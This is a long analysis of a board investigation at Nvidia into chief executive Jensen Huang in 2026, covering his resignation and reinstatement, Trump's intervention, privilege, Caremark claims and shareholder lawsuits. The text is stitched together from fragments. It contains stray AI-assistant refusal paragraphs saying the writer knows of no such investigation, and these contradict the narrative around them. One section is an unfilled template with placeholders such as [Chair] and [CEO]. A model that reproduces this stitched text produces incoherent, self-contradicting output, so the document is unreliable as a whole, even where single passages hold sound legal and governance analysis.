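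Anything Kim writes may also be subpoenaed, and the directors will have to decide how much privilege to claim. If senators subpoena the directors, the directors will have to testify about events that may fall within the inquiry they are supervising.

The government could help most by saying whether American agencies have seen Nvidia's secrets in Chinese hands, which can't be determined from the company's records. The committee should ask the agencies in writing. Officials might refuse to answer or offer only a general reassurance, and Kim should report which happened in the findings.

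## Deciding whether the chief executive stays while the investigation runs

Kim's inquiry may take months. If Huang runs Nvidia during that time, nearly every witness inside the company will work for the man Kim is asking about, but if he steps aside, the company loses its founder before the lawyers have reported on what he did. A board has to choose early, with few facts, and it has five main options.

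| Option | Witnesses | Evidence | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full duties | They answer questions about the person who sets their pay | He keeps his devices and his authority over the staff who hold the records | Least disruption, though he may be distracted |
| Reduced duties | Safer, if he has no say over their jobs | He loses authority over the relevant records | He still runs most of the company |
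| Paid leave | Freer to talk, but he may return | The company can take its devices back, and he must still cooperate | A deputy takes over for an unknown period |
| Resignation | Freer still | The company keeps its records but loses most of its hold over him | The board has to find a successor |
| Dismissal | Freer still | As with resignation, and he may sue | As with resignation, plus a possible fight over pay |

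Letting the chief executive keep his full duties makes sense when little evidence supports the allegation, because the board then imposes no penalty before it has any findings. The directors can order him not to discuss the inquiry with employees, but they can't easily check whether he obeys. Witnesses may also guess what he would like them to say.

Reducing a chief executive's duties works best when the problem is narrow. Nvidia's directors could have taken Huang off China sales, export compliance and every decision about a witness's pay or job. They could also have told the legal and security departments to report to the investigating committee. But Huang has some 60 executives reporting to him and reads emails from across the company, so he would have struggled to stay out of one part of it.

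Paid leave is usually the safest choice when the allegation is serious. It implies no finding of guilt, the board can reverse it, and the executive still has to answer the lawyers' questions if he wants to keep his job. The main drawback is that customers and staff don't know who will be in charge in six months.

If the chief executive resigns or is dismissed, employees can talk more easily, but the company has less power to make him, the most important witness, cooperate. He can refuse an interview unless he has agreed in writing to give one. Dismissing him for misconduct also requires evidence, which the board may not have until the lawyers finish.

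### From confidence to resignation

On 8 November the directors kept Huang on full duties. They announced no limits on his role and declared their confidence in him. YAC News criticised that declaration as a judgement made before the inquiry had begun. Leave would have been the better choice, because Huang had admitted to the relationship behind the inquiry and Teter, a likely witness, was his subordinate. Nvidia has not disclosed whether the directors considered leave.

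The directors seem to have acted reluctantly. Bloomberg reports that most of them did not want to take a public position even after Huang had confessed to Teter. Teter, who is also the board's secretary, told them they had to act. Keeping Huang in charge may also have done less for the business than they hoped. He normally answered employees' emails at once, day or night, but his replies slowed as the scandal grew.

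On 10 November President Trump urged Huang in a phone call to fight for his job, according to a New York Times report cited in Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026). The next day the Times, citing five people who had worked at Nvidia, reported that Huang had also had a relationship with a vice-president who reported directly to him. The Wall Street Journal reported that directors were preparing to push him out over the two relationships. *Jensen Huang Reportedly Had Third Affair; Nvidia Exit Caps Week of Scandal* (Hanson, 2026) describes both articles. If the directors learned of the second relationship from a newspaper, three days after vouching for him, that would help explain how fast they then moved.

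I don't know of any Nvidia board investigation of Jensen Huang, or of his resignation, so I can't write this paragraph as fact. If this happened after my training data ends, I can write it from the Form 8-K and news reports if you share them. If the scenario is fictional, I can write it with an invented company and chief executive.

Later on 12 November, Reuters reported a relationship with a second Nvidia employee, citing two people familiar with the matter. Nvidia declined to comment. The board had already accepted the resignation, so the report can't have prompted its decision, although the directors may already have known about the alleged relationship.

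Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive and kept her finance job. She therefore held two roles that normally check each other, three weeks before Nvidia disclosed weaknesses in its financial controls. She had also worked for Huang for 13 years, so witnesses could not be sure she was neutral. But quarterly results were due in five days, and an outsider would have had little time to learn the numbers.

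The board also made Harvey Jones its first chair and began looking inside and outside the company for a permanent chief executive. Jones's appointment didn't bring in anyone new, because he has been a director since 1993, but it gave the directors a leader of their own who could speak for them in public.

The resignation made it harder for Kim to question Huang. Huang hired the law firm Paul Weiss, and a former executive with his own lawyers can negotiate when he will talk and about what. Huang promised publicly on 17 November to cooperate with the investigation, but Nvidia has not disclosed whether he signed an agreement to do so.

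### Conduct or candour

[Chair] first explained the board's decision publicly on [date], at the start of [Company]'s quarterly earnings call. According to [source], he said that [CEO] had "[quote on the resignation]" after the disclosure of "[quote on the conduct]". The directors had accepted the resignation unanimously and hired a search firm. [Chair] added that the board did not intend to reinstate [CEO].

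I know of no Nvidia board investigation of Jensen Huang, and no Bloomberg report that the board forced him out, so this paragraph covers only the general practice.

Boards often let a chief executive resign when they would otherwise dismiss him. Whether the departure is called a resignation or a dismissal can affect how much pay and stock he keeps.

Huang had written on X earlier that day that he "would be honored" to return. Jones's reply described what the board intended at the time, which left the directors free to change their minds. Most listeners, including employees deciding how frankly to speak to Kim, would still have taken it as final.

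Jones refused to take questions about the resignation or the investigation, and none of the eight analysts on the call pressed him. Kress told the analysts that employees had "diverse opinions" about the change but business was continuing as usual. Her message to investors was "we've got this", according to Revell (2026) in *Nvidia interim CEO says 'we’ve got this'*.

I don't know of any Nvidia board investigation of Jensen Huang, so I can't write this paragraph as fact. If you share the articles you're working from, I can write it from them. I could also write about how boards generally decide whether a chief executive stays during an investigation.

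The sources were anonymous, and The Korea Daily's summary is second-hand. But the summary also describes a staff meeting on 18 November at which Jones cited personal conduct and a lack of candour as reasons the resignation had become unavoidable. If the summary is accurate, the chair confirmed part of Wired's account.

Which of the two explanations is correct matters for Huang's return. A board can move on from an affair it decides is over, but if a chief executive has misled his directors, they also have to question what he has told them about sales, customers and China.

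Wired's account is also hard to reconcile with Huang's Senate testimony on 3 December that the directors had not directly questioned him about his affairs until recently. He may have meant that in 2025 they asked about his business dealings with Alice Huang and never mentioned an affair. Kim can compare the board's minutes with the memories of the directors, who in that part of the inquiry are witnesses to the conduct they are judging.

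### The argument over bringing him back

Huang's supporters began campaigning within days. Elon Musk and the investor Gavin Baker signed a petition demanding "due process, not mob justice". Paul Graham, a founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that everyone in tech except the board thought Huang's removal was a huge mistake (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*).

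The supporters reasonably objected to the process, because the board promised an investigation on 8 November and parted with Huang four days later, before the lawyers could have found much. They also had a business argument. Michael Feldman, a portfolio manager at ClearBridge Investments, told Reuters that Nvidia's plans for its next chips were largely set, but that the company might carry them out less well without Huang, who had been the "chief conductor" of a very complex system.

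But due process did not require the board to give Huang his job back. The board could have put him on paid leave, with Kress in charge, and waited for Kim's report before deciding whether he should stay.

Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, opposed Huang's return. *What a tiny chorus of the 'Bring Back Jensen' tech bros*, which he wrote with two colleagues and Bill George (2026), says that affairs with subordinates compromise the subordinates and make everyone else suspect favouritism. It cites other boards that removed chief executives over personal relationships, including those of Hewlett-Packard, McDonald's, Intel and Nestlé. Nvidia's code of conduct, which opens with a letter from Huang, lists personal relationships as a possible conflict of interest.

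They had supported Steve Jobs's return to Apple and Sam Altman's to OpenAI, but they considered Huang's case different, mainly because of exports. They quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said on 15 November that Nvidia had a "culture of noncompliance" with the limits on chip sales to China.

The four writers make a good case on conduct. Jones told investors two days later that Huang's behaviour had been inconsistent with the code, so the board had already reached a conclusion on that point. The writers' export argument depends more on facts that Kim and the government are still investigating. Even if Nvidia sold chips improperly, Huang may not have known.

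After the earnings call, *Nvidia's tutorial on genuine good governance* (Sonnenfeld, Steven Tian and Stephen Henriques, 2026) argued that the results proved "once and for all" that Nvidia did not need Huang. Revenue for the quarter was $115.8 billion, about $7 billion more than analysts had expected. But the quarter ended in October, when Huang was still chief executive. Kress's forecast was better evidence for this view, but it was still a forecast, and she had been in charge for five days.

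### Trump's intervention

The directors reversed themselves over the weekend of 21 and 22 November. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that administration officials spent that weekend planning Huang's return and offered the company assurances. Semafor reported that Trump argued for reinstatement on a call with the board hours before the directors voted. Raw Story's *White House brags about Trump's meddling* (2026) repeats that report and adds that the White House confirmed he was "totally involved".

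The board voted on the Sunday, according to Kahl (2026) in *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal*. On Monday 23 November, Nvidia announced that the board had unanimously restored Huang as president, chief executive and director. Kress returned to being only chief financial officer, and Jones remained chair.

The board gave two main reasons. After "a series of discussions and meetings" with Huang, the directors were satisfied with his candour and his ability to lead. They were also confident, based on input from senior levels of the U.S. government, that his return posed no national security risk.

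Trump claimed more of the credit. Gioino (2026), in *'Totally involved'*, quotes him saying "I convinced" the directors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia’s board before Jensen Huang’s return*, reports that he also said the directors had asked him for an assurance on national security before they acted.

The directors were right to consult the government, since only officials could tell them whether the agencies considered Huang a risk. But Trump was a poor source of a neutral answer. He had urged Huang to fight for his job on 10 November, the day the directors hired Kim, and his government takes a percentage of Nvidia's revenue from some chip sales to China.

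Trump told CNBC on 23 November that "we've done a very thorough investigation" and that Huang "did nothing wrong", apart from bad judgement in what he called somewhat unrelated incidents. In that answer, he did not say who had investigated or what they had examined. The interview appears in *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026).

Eleven days earlier, the government had sounded much less certain. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said on 12 November that the Justice Department had not concluded whether Alice Huang was a spy, according to Reuters. CNN's sources said the same day that the intelligence did not prove that she was, and that officials disagreed about its strength. One of them also said that intercepted communications suggested Chinese intelligence had information from someone with close access to Huang and Nvidia, Hanson reports. These accounts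 are anonymous and partly favourable to Huang, but they indicate that the question was unresolved.

The agencies may have settled by 22 November whether Huang's return is safe. If so, the board should have a written assessment from them, and Nvidia could disclose that it exists without revealing its contents. A president's assurance by phone would be much weaker support for the board's confidence. Even a sound assurance about his return would not establish whether any secrets left the company in 2024.

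Peter Cohan, who teaches management at Babson College, and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, both criticized the intervention. Huamani and Chan quote Cohan as saying that the board should have heard Trump out and kept looking for a new chief executive. Bonta said that the president's role "does not bode well" for impartial enforcement of federal law. In a separate inquiry over which Trump has no authority, Bonta's department has asked Nvidia whether chips or confidential information went to China and whether the company misled investors.

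### What the share price did

Accounts of the market's reaction differ mostly because they use figures from different times of day. On 12 November, the day of the resignation, Nvidia's shares opened 14 per cent down and recovered most of the loss. Reuters and Hanson agree that the shares closed 4.3 per cent lower. The shares had already fallen 27 per cent from their October record by the previous evening, while Huang was still in charge.

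On 17 November the shares rose nearly 5 per cent in after-hours trading, to about $163, after the strong results and Jones's statement that Huang would not return. They fell sharply later that week. On 23 November the shares were up 29 per cent just before trading opened and about 34 per cent around midday, according to Nolan. Patel (2026), in *Nvidia shows what happens when a board forgets its job*, puts the rise at 30 per cent.

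A rise of that size reverses a fall of about 23 per cent, far more than the shares lost on the day Huang resigned. Some of the rise may reflect relief that the White House was backing the company, and some may reflect the end of uncertainty. Even so, investors plainly wanted him back. Dan Ives, an analyst at Yorkville Ives, said the board knew it had "no choice". When asked whether the falling share price had influenced his push, Trump said "Probably so", but added that the long term mattered more.

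Tejal Patel runs SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds and presses large technology companies to disclose more about their AI spending. She argues that nothing about Nvidia's prospects changed on 23 November and that investors were dazzled by Huang. She overstates her case, because a company's prospects depend partly on who runs it, and Nvidia had also gained the president's public support.

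Her criticism of the directors is more convincing. She argues that a board should plan for the loss of its chief executive and restrain one who is too headstrong. Nvidia's directors had worked for decades with a founder who was now 63, yet they could not offer investors a successor they trusted. Kahl accepts that reinstatement may have been the least harmful choice left by 22 November, but she blames the board for having so few other options.

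The directors have to consider the share price, since they work for the shareholders. But they can't learn from it whether Huang was honest with them or whether restricted chips reached China. Investors may have been betting that the findings would be harmless, or that no one would act on harmful ones.

### Can the board employ Huang and investigate him?

Nvidia's position is that it can do both, since the board restored Huang and promised to finish the investigation in the same announcement.

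This is sound in principle. Choosing who should run the company now is a business decision, separate from the factual question of what happened in 2024 and 2025. Delaware courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors make honestly, on good information and without a personal interest. A board can keep a chief executive during an inquiry and dismiss him if the findings are bad.

Kahl, who writes about corporate governance, objects that the board did not address its reasons for Huang's exit when it explained his return. On 17 November Jones told investors that Huang had left over personal conduct. Six days later the board cited his candour and national security, but did not say whether it had changed its mind about the conduct or decided to overlook it.

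Jones's reported remarks to staff weaken this objection slightly. If a lack of candour helped force Huang out, the board had a reason to address it before bringing him back. But the directors then have to explain how Huang regained their trust by 22 November when they had stopped trusting him by the 11th. He may have told them everything in their meetings, but they could not have known whether his account was complete, because Kim had been at work for less than two weeks.

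In those meetings, the directors also did part of Kim's job, and they questioned Huang, the main subject, first when he should have been questioned last. He has now given his account to the people who will judge it and has seen which answers satisfied them. Kim should ask for any notes of the meetings and interview the directors about what Huang told them.

The biggest difficulty is that the vote was unanimous, so whoever sits on the investigating committee voted for Huang's return and endorsed his candour while their own lawyers were still investigating him. If Kim finds that Huang misled the board, they will have to accept that he also misled them in November, or that they did not ask him enough questions.

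Jones's announcement of "every confidence" in Huang makes it harder for the directors to argue that they judged only whether he should work during the inquiry. That argument would be persuasive if they had voted only to let him work, much as a judge can grant bail without deciding whether the defendant is guilty. But a judge who grants bail does not usually announce confidence in the defendant.

They could also argue that Kim, not the committee, is finding the facts. That protects the interviews and document searches if the committee doesn't interfere, but not the decisions the committee still makes, such as whether to pursue a new lead and what to recommend at the end.

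A third reply is that these directors have shown they can change their minds and act against Huang. They expressed confidence in him on 8 November, accepted his resignation three days later and took him back eleven days after that. But newspaper reports preceded the first reversal, and a presidential campaign and a falling share price preceded the second. Nothing the directors have published suggests that their investigators' evidence prompted either one.

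Finally, the committee may have seen early findings from Kim that supported Huang's account. That would be the best answer, because the vote would then rest partly on evidence. But Nvidia has not claimed this, though it had strong reason to mention it on 23 November.

The board could have avoided much of this by asking the committee's members to abstain. If the committee has three members, the other seven directors could have voted without them. Their decision would have looked less impressive than a unanimous one, but the committee's members would have taken no public position on Huang's honesty. If all ten directors sit on the committee, abstention would have left nobody to vote, which is another reason to keep such committees small.

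The vote also makes it harder to act on a bad report. Kahl reports that Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia, told the Times that the directors were in effect choosing to "roll the dice" on the results. Kahl doubts that they could realistically remove Huang a second time. At a share price near $150, the rise on 23 November added roughly $1 trillion to Nvidia's value. If the directors dismissed him again, they would expect to lose much of that gain and would also have to defy the president.

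The board could still remove Huang a second time. Clear proof that he had passed on secrets or knowingly helped to divert chips would probably force it to act, and the government might act first. The vote matters more if the findings are ambiguous, for instance if Kim reports that Huang broke the conflict-of-interest policy and gave the directors incomplete answers. A board that had taken no position might dismiss a chief executive for that, but this board has already rehired Huang knowing at least part of it.

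Employees can make the same calculation. Anyone who spoke to Kim's team between 17 and 22 November had heard Jones, the chair, say that Huang was not coming back. Those witnesses now work for Huang again, and colleagues whom Kim has yet to interview have seen how little the witnesses could rely on that statement. Kress is in a particularly awkward position because she replaced Huang, returned to working for him, and then signed the December notice about senior managers' failure to report relationships.

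Nvidia has limited Huang's control in some ways. It is hiring a chief compliance officer who will report to the governance committee rather than to him, and the independent directors now have their own chair. These changes should help the company detect future problems, but Nvidia has not announced any limit on Huang's role while Kim investigates past conduct.

The board can still set such limits. It could take Huang off decisions about Megaspeed and related customers, and make his next stock award depend on the findings. The directors should also agree in writing, before Kim reports, which findings would end Huang's employment. Agreeing will be much harder once they know what he did and how dismissing him might affect the share price.

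## Reporting the findings and answering to shareholders

Kim will report his findings to the investigating committee, whose members will then decide who else to tell. They have wide discretion because no general rule in American law requires a company to publish the results of an internal investigation.

An oral briefing is the quickest way to report the findings. The lawyers take the directors through the evidence in a few hours, sometimes with slides that they collect afterwards. This leaves little on paper for an opponent to obtain, but the directors have nothing to reread and may later disagree about what they heard. A confidential written report lets them check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, but shareholders' lawyers and Congress can try to obtain it.

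The board can publish a summary of the main findings in the company's own words, often only a page or two long, but readers can't tell what the company left out. A full report, like those Kim wrote on Cuomo and the FDIC, lets outsiders judge the evidence themselves, although the lawyers would first have to remove trade secrets and some witnesses' names.

The difference matters a great deal for questions such as whether secrets leaked. The statement "We found no evidence of a leak" could be true if Kim had searched every device Huang used, but also if Huang had withheld his personal phone. Shareholders would need a fuller account to know which had happened.

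### How privilege works, and how a company loses it

Privilege begins when the committee asks Kim for legal advice. It covers their confidential communications, including his report, and usually his interviews with employees. A related rule, work-product protection, covers notes and drafts that lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Kim's team can easily show that it expects one, since shareholders have already sued.

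Neither rule protects the underlying facts. An email from Huang to Megaspeed doesn't become privileged because Kim has read it, and a shareholder's lawyer could still question Huang under oath about the same events. But a lawyer suing Nvidia normally can't get Kim's finished account, which could save months of work because the evidence is already sorted and the contradictions are marked.

A company can waive privilege by showing the protected material to an outsider. Most federal appeals courts don't let a company share privileged advice with the government and then withhold it from everyone else. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, took this view in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), even though prosecutors had agreed to keep the material confidential. If the committee gave Kim's report to the Justice Department to prove that Nvidia was cooperating, investors suing Nvidia in San Francisco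 could therefore ask for it too.

Delaware judges have been more lenient. In *Saito v. McKesson* (2002), the Court of Chancery let a company withhold work product from a shareholder even though it had shared it with the SEC under a confidentiality agreement. But Nvidia faces lawsuits in both places, so its lawyers have to plan for the stricter rule.

Sharing findings orally instead of in writing can still waive legal protection. In *SEC v. Herrera* (2017), a federal judge in Florida ruled that a company's lawyers had waived protection for their interview notes by describing them aloud to SEC staff. Former executives of the company could then demand the notes.

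Publishing a report waives protection for whatever the company prints. A judge may extend the waiver to unpublished interview notes on the same subject if withholding them would be unfair, for instance because the company is using the report to defend itself. This is the main legal reason boards publish so little. A less respectable reason is that a detailed report may embarrass them.

Nvidia can cooperate with prosecutors without giving them Kim's report. His team can hand over emails and shipping records, which were never privileged. Under Justice Department policy, companies earn credit for disclosing facts and don't have to waive privilege to get it.

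Nvidia's outside auditor will also want answers, because auditors rely partly on what executives tell them and Nvidia has just admitted that senior managers failed to report relationships as company policy required. If the auditor learns too little, it can refuse to approve the annual accounts for the year ending in January. The committee may therefore have to share some findings with the auditor early in 2027, even if it tells the public nothing.

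The best arrangement would be to publish the facts in a report and keep the legal advice in a confidential memo. Nvidia would give up legal protection for the published facts and perhaps for some interview notes. That is a real drawback, but much of the evidence will probably come out through Congress and the courts anyway, and Nvidia needs the officials who license its exports to believe the findings.

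### What Nvidia has promised

Nvidia has promised that the investigation "will proceed to conclusion", but the directors could keep that promise by having Kim brief only the committee. The company has not committed to publishing a report or summary, or even to announcing that the investigation has ended. Its only other commitment, made on 8 November, is to provide updates "as appropriate".

Securities rules could require Nvidia to disclose some of the findings indirectly. It would have to file a Form 8-K if Huang left again, and it must describe in its accounts any weaknesses in its controls and any large losses it expects from lawsuits or penalties. Investors learn about consequences from such disclosures, but often very little about what happened.

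Congress could also demand answers. Senators have talked of subpoenaing the directors, and, unlike courts, congressional committees don't consider themselves bound by attorney-client privilege.

Shareholders can also press the board, because they elect the directors each June. Erick Russell, Connecticut's treasurer, will help decide how the state's pension funds vote. He said after Huang's Senate testimony that the directors had "a lot of convincing to do", according to The Straits Times' *As Huang falters before lawmakers, Nvidia board confronts governance test* (2026). Russell and other public investors could withhold their votes from directors unless the board publishes a report. A single state fund can't remove a director, but a large protest vote would be hard for the board to ignore.

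Bill Birmingham, head of research at the investment firm Rex Financial, told Reuters in the same article that the directors were very unlikely to replace the chief executive before they had the findings. If he is right, investors are waiting for findings that may never be made public.

### The Caremark claim

A shareholder who believes the directors ignored the danger can bring a Caremark claim, named after a 1996 Delaware case. The claim is derivative, so any damages would go to Nvidia. Most large Delaware companies protect their directors from paying damages for carelessness. The shareholder therefore has to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were failing to do their job.

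The Delaware Supreme Court described two ways to show this in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Either the directors made no real attempt to set up a system to monitor a central risk, or they had a system and consciously ignored the warnings that reached them.

The case of Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, concerned the lack of a system for the board to oversee food safety. In 2015 listeria in the company's ice cream killed three people, and it recalled all its products. A shareholder obtained the board's records and found no committee responsible for food safety and no regular discussion of it. Managers had received alarming test results, but nothing in the minutes suggested they had told the board.

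In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Blue Bell's directors pointed out that the company had food-safety manuals and that government inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this did not show that the directors had tried to oversee safety themselves, and it revived the lawsuit, which a lower court had dismissed.

Boeing's shareholders sued under both branches. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular reports on it. They also alleged that, after the first crash, the directors treated it largely as a public-relations problem while the 737 MAX kept flying. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed both claims to proceed, and the case settled for $237.5 million.

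Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) applied these precedents to Nvidia in *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door*, the day before Huang's resignation became public. They argued that the directors had missed obvious warnings and had apparently been satisfied with Huang's assurance that his dealings with Megaspeed were normal. They asked who had conducted the review that cleared Megaspeed, whether those reviewers had reported to independent directors or to management, and whether the board had ever discussed the customer.

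Those are good questions, but the two writers overstate what the law requires when they suggest that directors must watch even for unforeseeable risks. A director can't consciously ignore a danger that nobody could have foreseen. Nvidia's exports don't raise that difficulty, because the danger of chips reaching China was obvious.

### Applying the test to Nvidia

Nvidia's board looks better than Blue Bell's on the first branch. Its governance committee had written responsibility for trade compliance, and the company employed a team for the daily work. A shareholder would have to show that the committee existed only on paper, perhaps with minutes that contained no discussion of exports. The lack of a chief compliance officer would help that argument, but a company can have a working system without one.

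The second branch is more promising because there were so many warnings about Megaspeed. Nothing public shows that the directors heard at the time about the 2024 inspection, the May 2025 request for sales records or Nvidia's decision later that year to stop selling to the customer. But they could hardly have missed the Times article of October 2025, though it would not have told them that Huang was having an affair. Culper Research's report followed in May 2026.

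A shareholder would still have to prove that the directors understood the warnings and deliberately did nothing, and that this harmed the company. Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed is a strong defence. Directors who heard about it could reasonably have thought that management was dealing with the problem, and Delaware law lets them rely in good faith on what managers report. Huang's testimony that they did not question him about his affairs until recently is awkward for them, but they may have asked about chip diversion.

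The usual reply to Sonnenfeld and Tian is that such claims rarely succeed. William Allen, the judge who decided *Caremark*, called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed one against directors of SolarWinds, whose software Russian hackers had used to break into government networks. The shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years. The judge thought this was poor oversight but did not find bad faith.

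The court also dismissed a claim against McDonald's directors in 2023. The directors knew about widespread complaints of sexual harassment, but they responded with new training and policies, and the court did not treat an imperfect response as bad faith. Earlier in the same case, the judge had ruled that executives also have a duty of oversight, so a shareholder can bring this kind of claim against Huang or Teter as well as the directors.

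SolarWinds is an imperfect precedent for Nvidia, because the shareholders there could not identify a law the company had broken. Nvidia's exports are subject to detailed legal limits, and Delaware judges treat a board that tolerates lawbreaking more harshly than one that misjudges a business risk. Still, nobody has established that Nvidia broke those limits. On the public record, a Caremark claim is plausible but not strong, and its prospects depend heavily on the board's minutes.

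### Getting at the minutes

Under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, a shareholder can demand company records before suing anyone for damages. The shareholder must have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, and some credible evidence to support the suspicion, but doesn't have to prove wrongdoing. Nvidia's admission about unreported relationships would probably be enough evidence to demand records about them, and the shareholder could cite the confirmed government investigation of Megaspeed to demand records about exports.

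Until March 2025, a judge could order a company to give a shareholder emails if its formal records didn't answer the shareholder's question. Delaware's legislature then limited most shareholder demands for records to a list of formal documents, including the minutes of board and committee meetings, the papers directors received before they acted, and directors' independence questionnaires. A judge can add other specific records only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and has clear and convincing evidence that they are essential. Shareholders therefore usually can't obtain text messages between Huang and a director.

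The governance committee's minutes from October 2025 onwards should show whether the directors discussed Megaspeed after the Times article, and who assured them that nothing was wrong. If the minutes don't mention it, that would also be evidence, as it was against Blue Bell's directors. The minutes from November 2026 might show whether the government's assurance about Huang came in writing, and whether any director proposed waiting for Kim.

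Minutes are a limited record because they are usually short and lawyers often edit them with future lawsuits in mind. As the board's secretary, Teter would normally have kept them, and he may be a witness.

Nvidia could black out legal advice, but privilege is weaker against a company's own shareholders. In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court ordered Wal-Mart to give a pension fund privileged documents about how the company had handled allegations of bribery in Mexico, because the fund had a serious claim and could not get the information elsewhere. Kim should write his report assuming that a judge may one day let a shareholder read it.

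### The lawsuits so far

Shareholders have not waited for the minutes or the findings. The table lists three of their lawsuits.

| Case | Court and filing date | Who would receive any damages | Main allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kistenmacher v. NVIDIA* | Federal court, Northern District of California, 9 November | Investors who bought Nvidia securities from 19 December 2024 to 12 November 2026 | Nvidia and Huang misled investors about Megaspeed and hid the risks of his conduct |
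| *Schnipper v. Huang* | Same court, 18 November | Nvidia | Executives and directors approved misleading filings and breached their duties |
| *Jennis v. Huang* | Delaware Court of Chancery, 4 December | Nvidia | The directors should not have reinstated Huang, who had concealed his relationship with Alice Huang |

*Kistenmacher* is a proposed securities fraud class action. Levine (2026), in *Nvidia Securities Class Action (NVDA)*, reports that the plaintiff objects to Nvidia's statements that it had found no evidence of diversion and that Huang's dealings with Megaspeed were normal. The plaintiff also argues that Nvidia should have disclosed Huang's relationships with Alice Huang and with employees. The amended complaint includes some evidence that helps the defence, such as a report that the Singapore authorities had too little evidence that the Megaspeed executive committed any offence.

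No judge has certified a class in the case, and Nvidia had not responded in court by 17 November. Investors have until 8 January 2027 to apply to lead the case, and Nvidia will then probably ask Judge Charles Breyer to dismiss it. Federal law normally stops investors from demanding documents until the judge has ruled on such a request, so this lawsuit is unlikely to produce answers soon.

The plaintiff can't win merely by showing that Huang broke Nvidia's code of conduct. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar claim against Hewlett-Packard, which had promoted its ethics code while its chief executive, Mark Hurd, was violating it. The judges treated the code as aspirational rather than as a guarantee that everyone obeyed it. Nvidia's specific statements about Megaspeed would support a stronger claim if the plaintiff can show that they were false and that the company knew it or was reckless.

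The damages could be large. The plaintiff cites share-price falls on 9, 10 and 12 November totaling $25.29 a share, or about $600 billion across the company. Any award would be far smaller, because many shareholders bought before the period began and the plaintiff would have to separate the effect of the alleged deception from that of other bad news. Even so, The Straits Times' *Nvidia board sued by investor for rehiring Jensen Huang after affairs* (2026), a Bloomberg story, suggests that the San Francisco cases could cost Nvidia more than the Delaware one.

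Nvidia told the SEC on 4 December that its weak controls had not caused errors in earlier financial statements, according to 凤凰网's *黄仁勋复职惹官司，英伟达董事会遭股东起诉，指调查未完便仓促决定* (2026), a Chinese report on the Delaware lawsuit. Correct accounts would help Nvidia, but they would not end the class action, which is mainly about what the company told the public.

Steve Schnipper's lawsuit names Huang, Kress, and current and former directors. He alleges that Nvidia's filings were misleading from October 2025 to November 2026, and he wants governance reforms as well as damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Derivative Suit Names Jensen Huang, Others* (2026). Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair* reports that a shareholder in California federal court has also accused directors and executives of making $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring warnings about the affair.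 To prove insider trading, that shareholder would have to show that the sellers had important nonpublic information and traded because of it.

Rob Jennis's lawsuit bears most directly on the board's investigation. His lawyers argue that the directors gave in to Trump and let his endorsement replace their own inquiry. They also wrote that the board "found that Jensen had lied to it for a year". The directors have published no such finding, though Jones reportedly cited a lack of candour to staff.

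To sue on Nvidia's behalf without first asking the board, Jennis has to show that at least six of its 11 members could not consider the request impartially. Even if a judge doubted the impartiality of Huang and the four longest-serving directors, Jennis would need at least one more. His lawyers argue that the unanimous vote proves that the board acts at Huang's direction. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that the board gave in to Trump, and with its decision to accept Huang's resignation 12 days earlier.

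Jennis may also struggle to prove the size of the loss. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia investor sues board for damage caused by rehiring Huang*, a Reuters story, reports that he points to Nvidia's $290 billion share buyback plan. He argues that Huang's concealment had inflated the share price when the board authorised the plan. But the loss would be only the amount Nvidia overpaid. In a hypothetical case where it spent $40 billion at prices 10 per cent too high, it would have lost about $3.6 billion.

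He sued only 11 days after the reinstatement, which left little time to obtain the minutes first. Delaware judges have long urged shareholders to inspect the records before they sue, and an early complaint based on news reports is easier to dismiss. Kim's findings could save or defeat this lawsuit, so the directors have another reason to think carefully about what he puts in writing.

### Changes made before the findings

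Nvidia began changing its oversight of exports without waiting for Kim. On 17 November it announced the export control committee, with Suzanne Nora Johnson as chair and Stephen Neal and John Dabiri as members. The company's national security and trade compliance teams now report directly to the committee, and to the chief executive on daily operations. Kress was chief executive at the time of the announcement, but Huang has since returned to the role.

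The committee will meet at least once a quarter, partly without management, and will hire outside experts. This should fix a weakness in oversight, because compliance staff who doubt a customer can take their concerns to directors without asking the chief executive, and exports are no longer just one item on the governance committee's long agenda. But Neal and Dabiri both came from the governance committee, so only Nora Johnson brings a fresh view of its earlier work.

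Quarterly meetings are also infrequent for a business that moves this fast. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary received more than 200 shipments in a year, or about 50 between quarterly meetings. The committee needs a rule requiring staff to alert it at once when they suspect diversion.

Nvidia has already weakened its plan for a chief compliance officer. On 23 November it announced that the officer would report to the governance committee. A week later it changed this so that the officer will report to both Huang and the board. A chief security officer and a new vice-president for global intelligence will report to Huang. The company is considering outside candidates for the compliance post.

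Adrian Balfour, founder of the advisory firm Envorso, told Reuters that compliance officers commonly report to both the chief executive and the board. He thought it mattered more who could hire, dismiss and pay them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026). John Busenbark, a management professor at Notre Dame, expected the post to be mostly ceremonial and feared it might give Huang more freedom by creating a "facade of monitoring".

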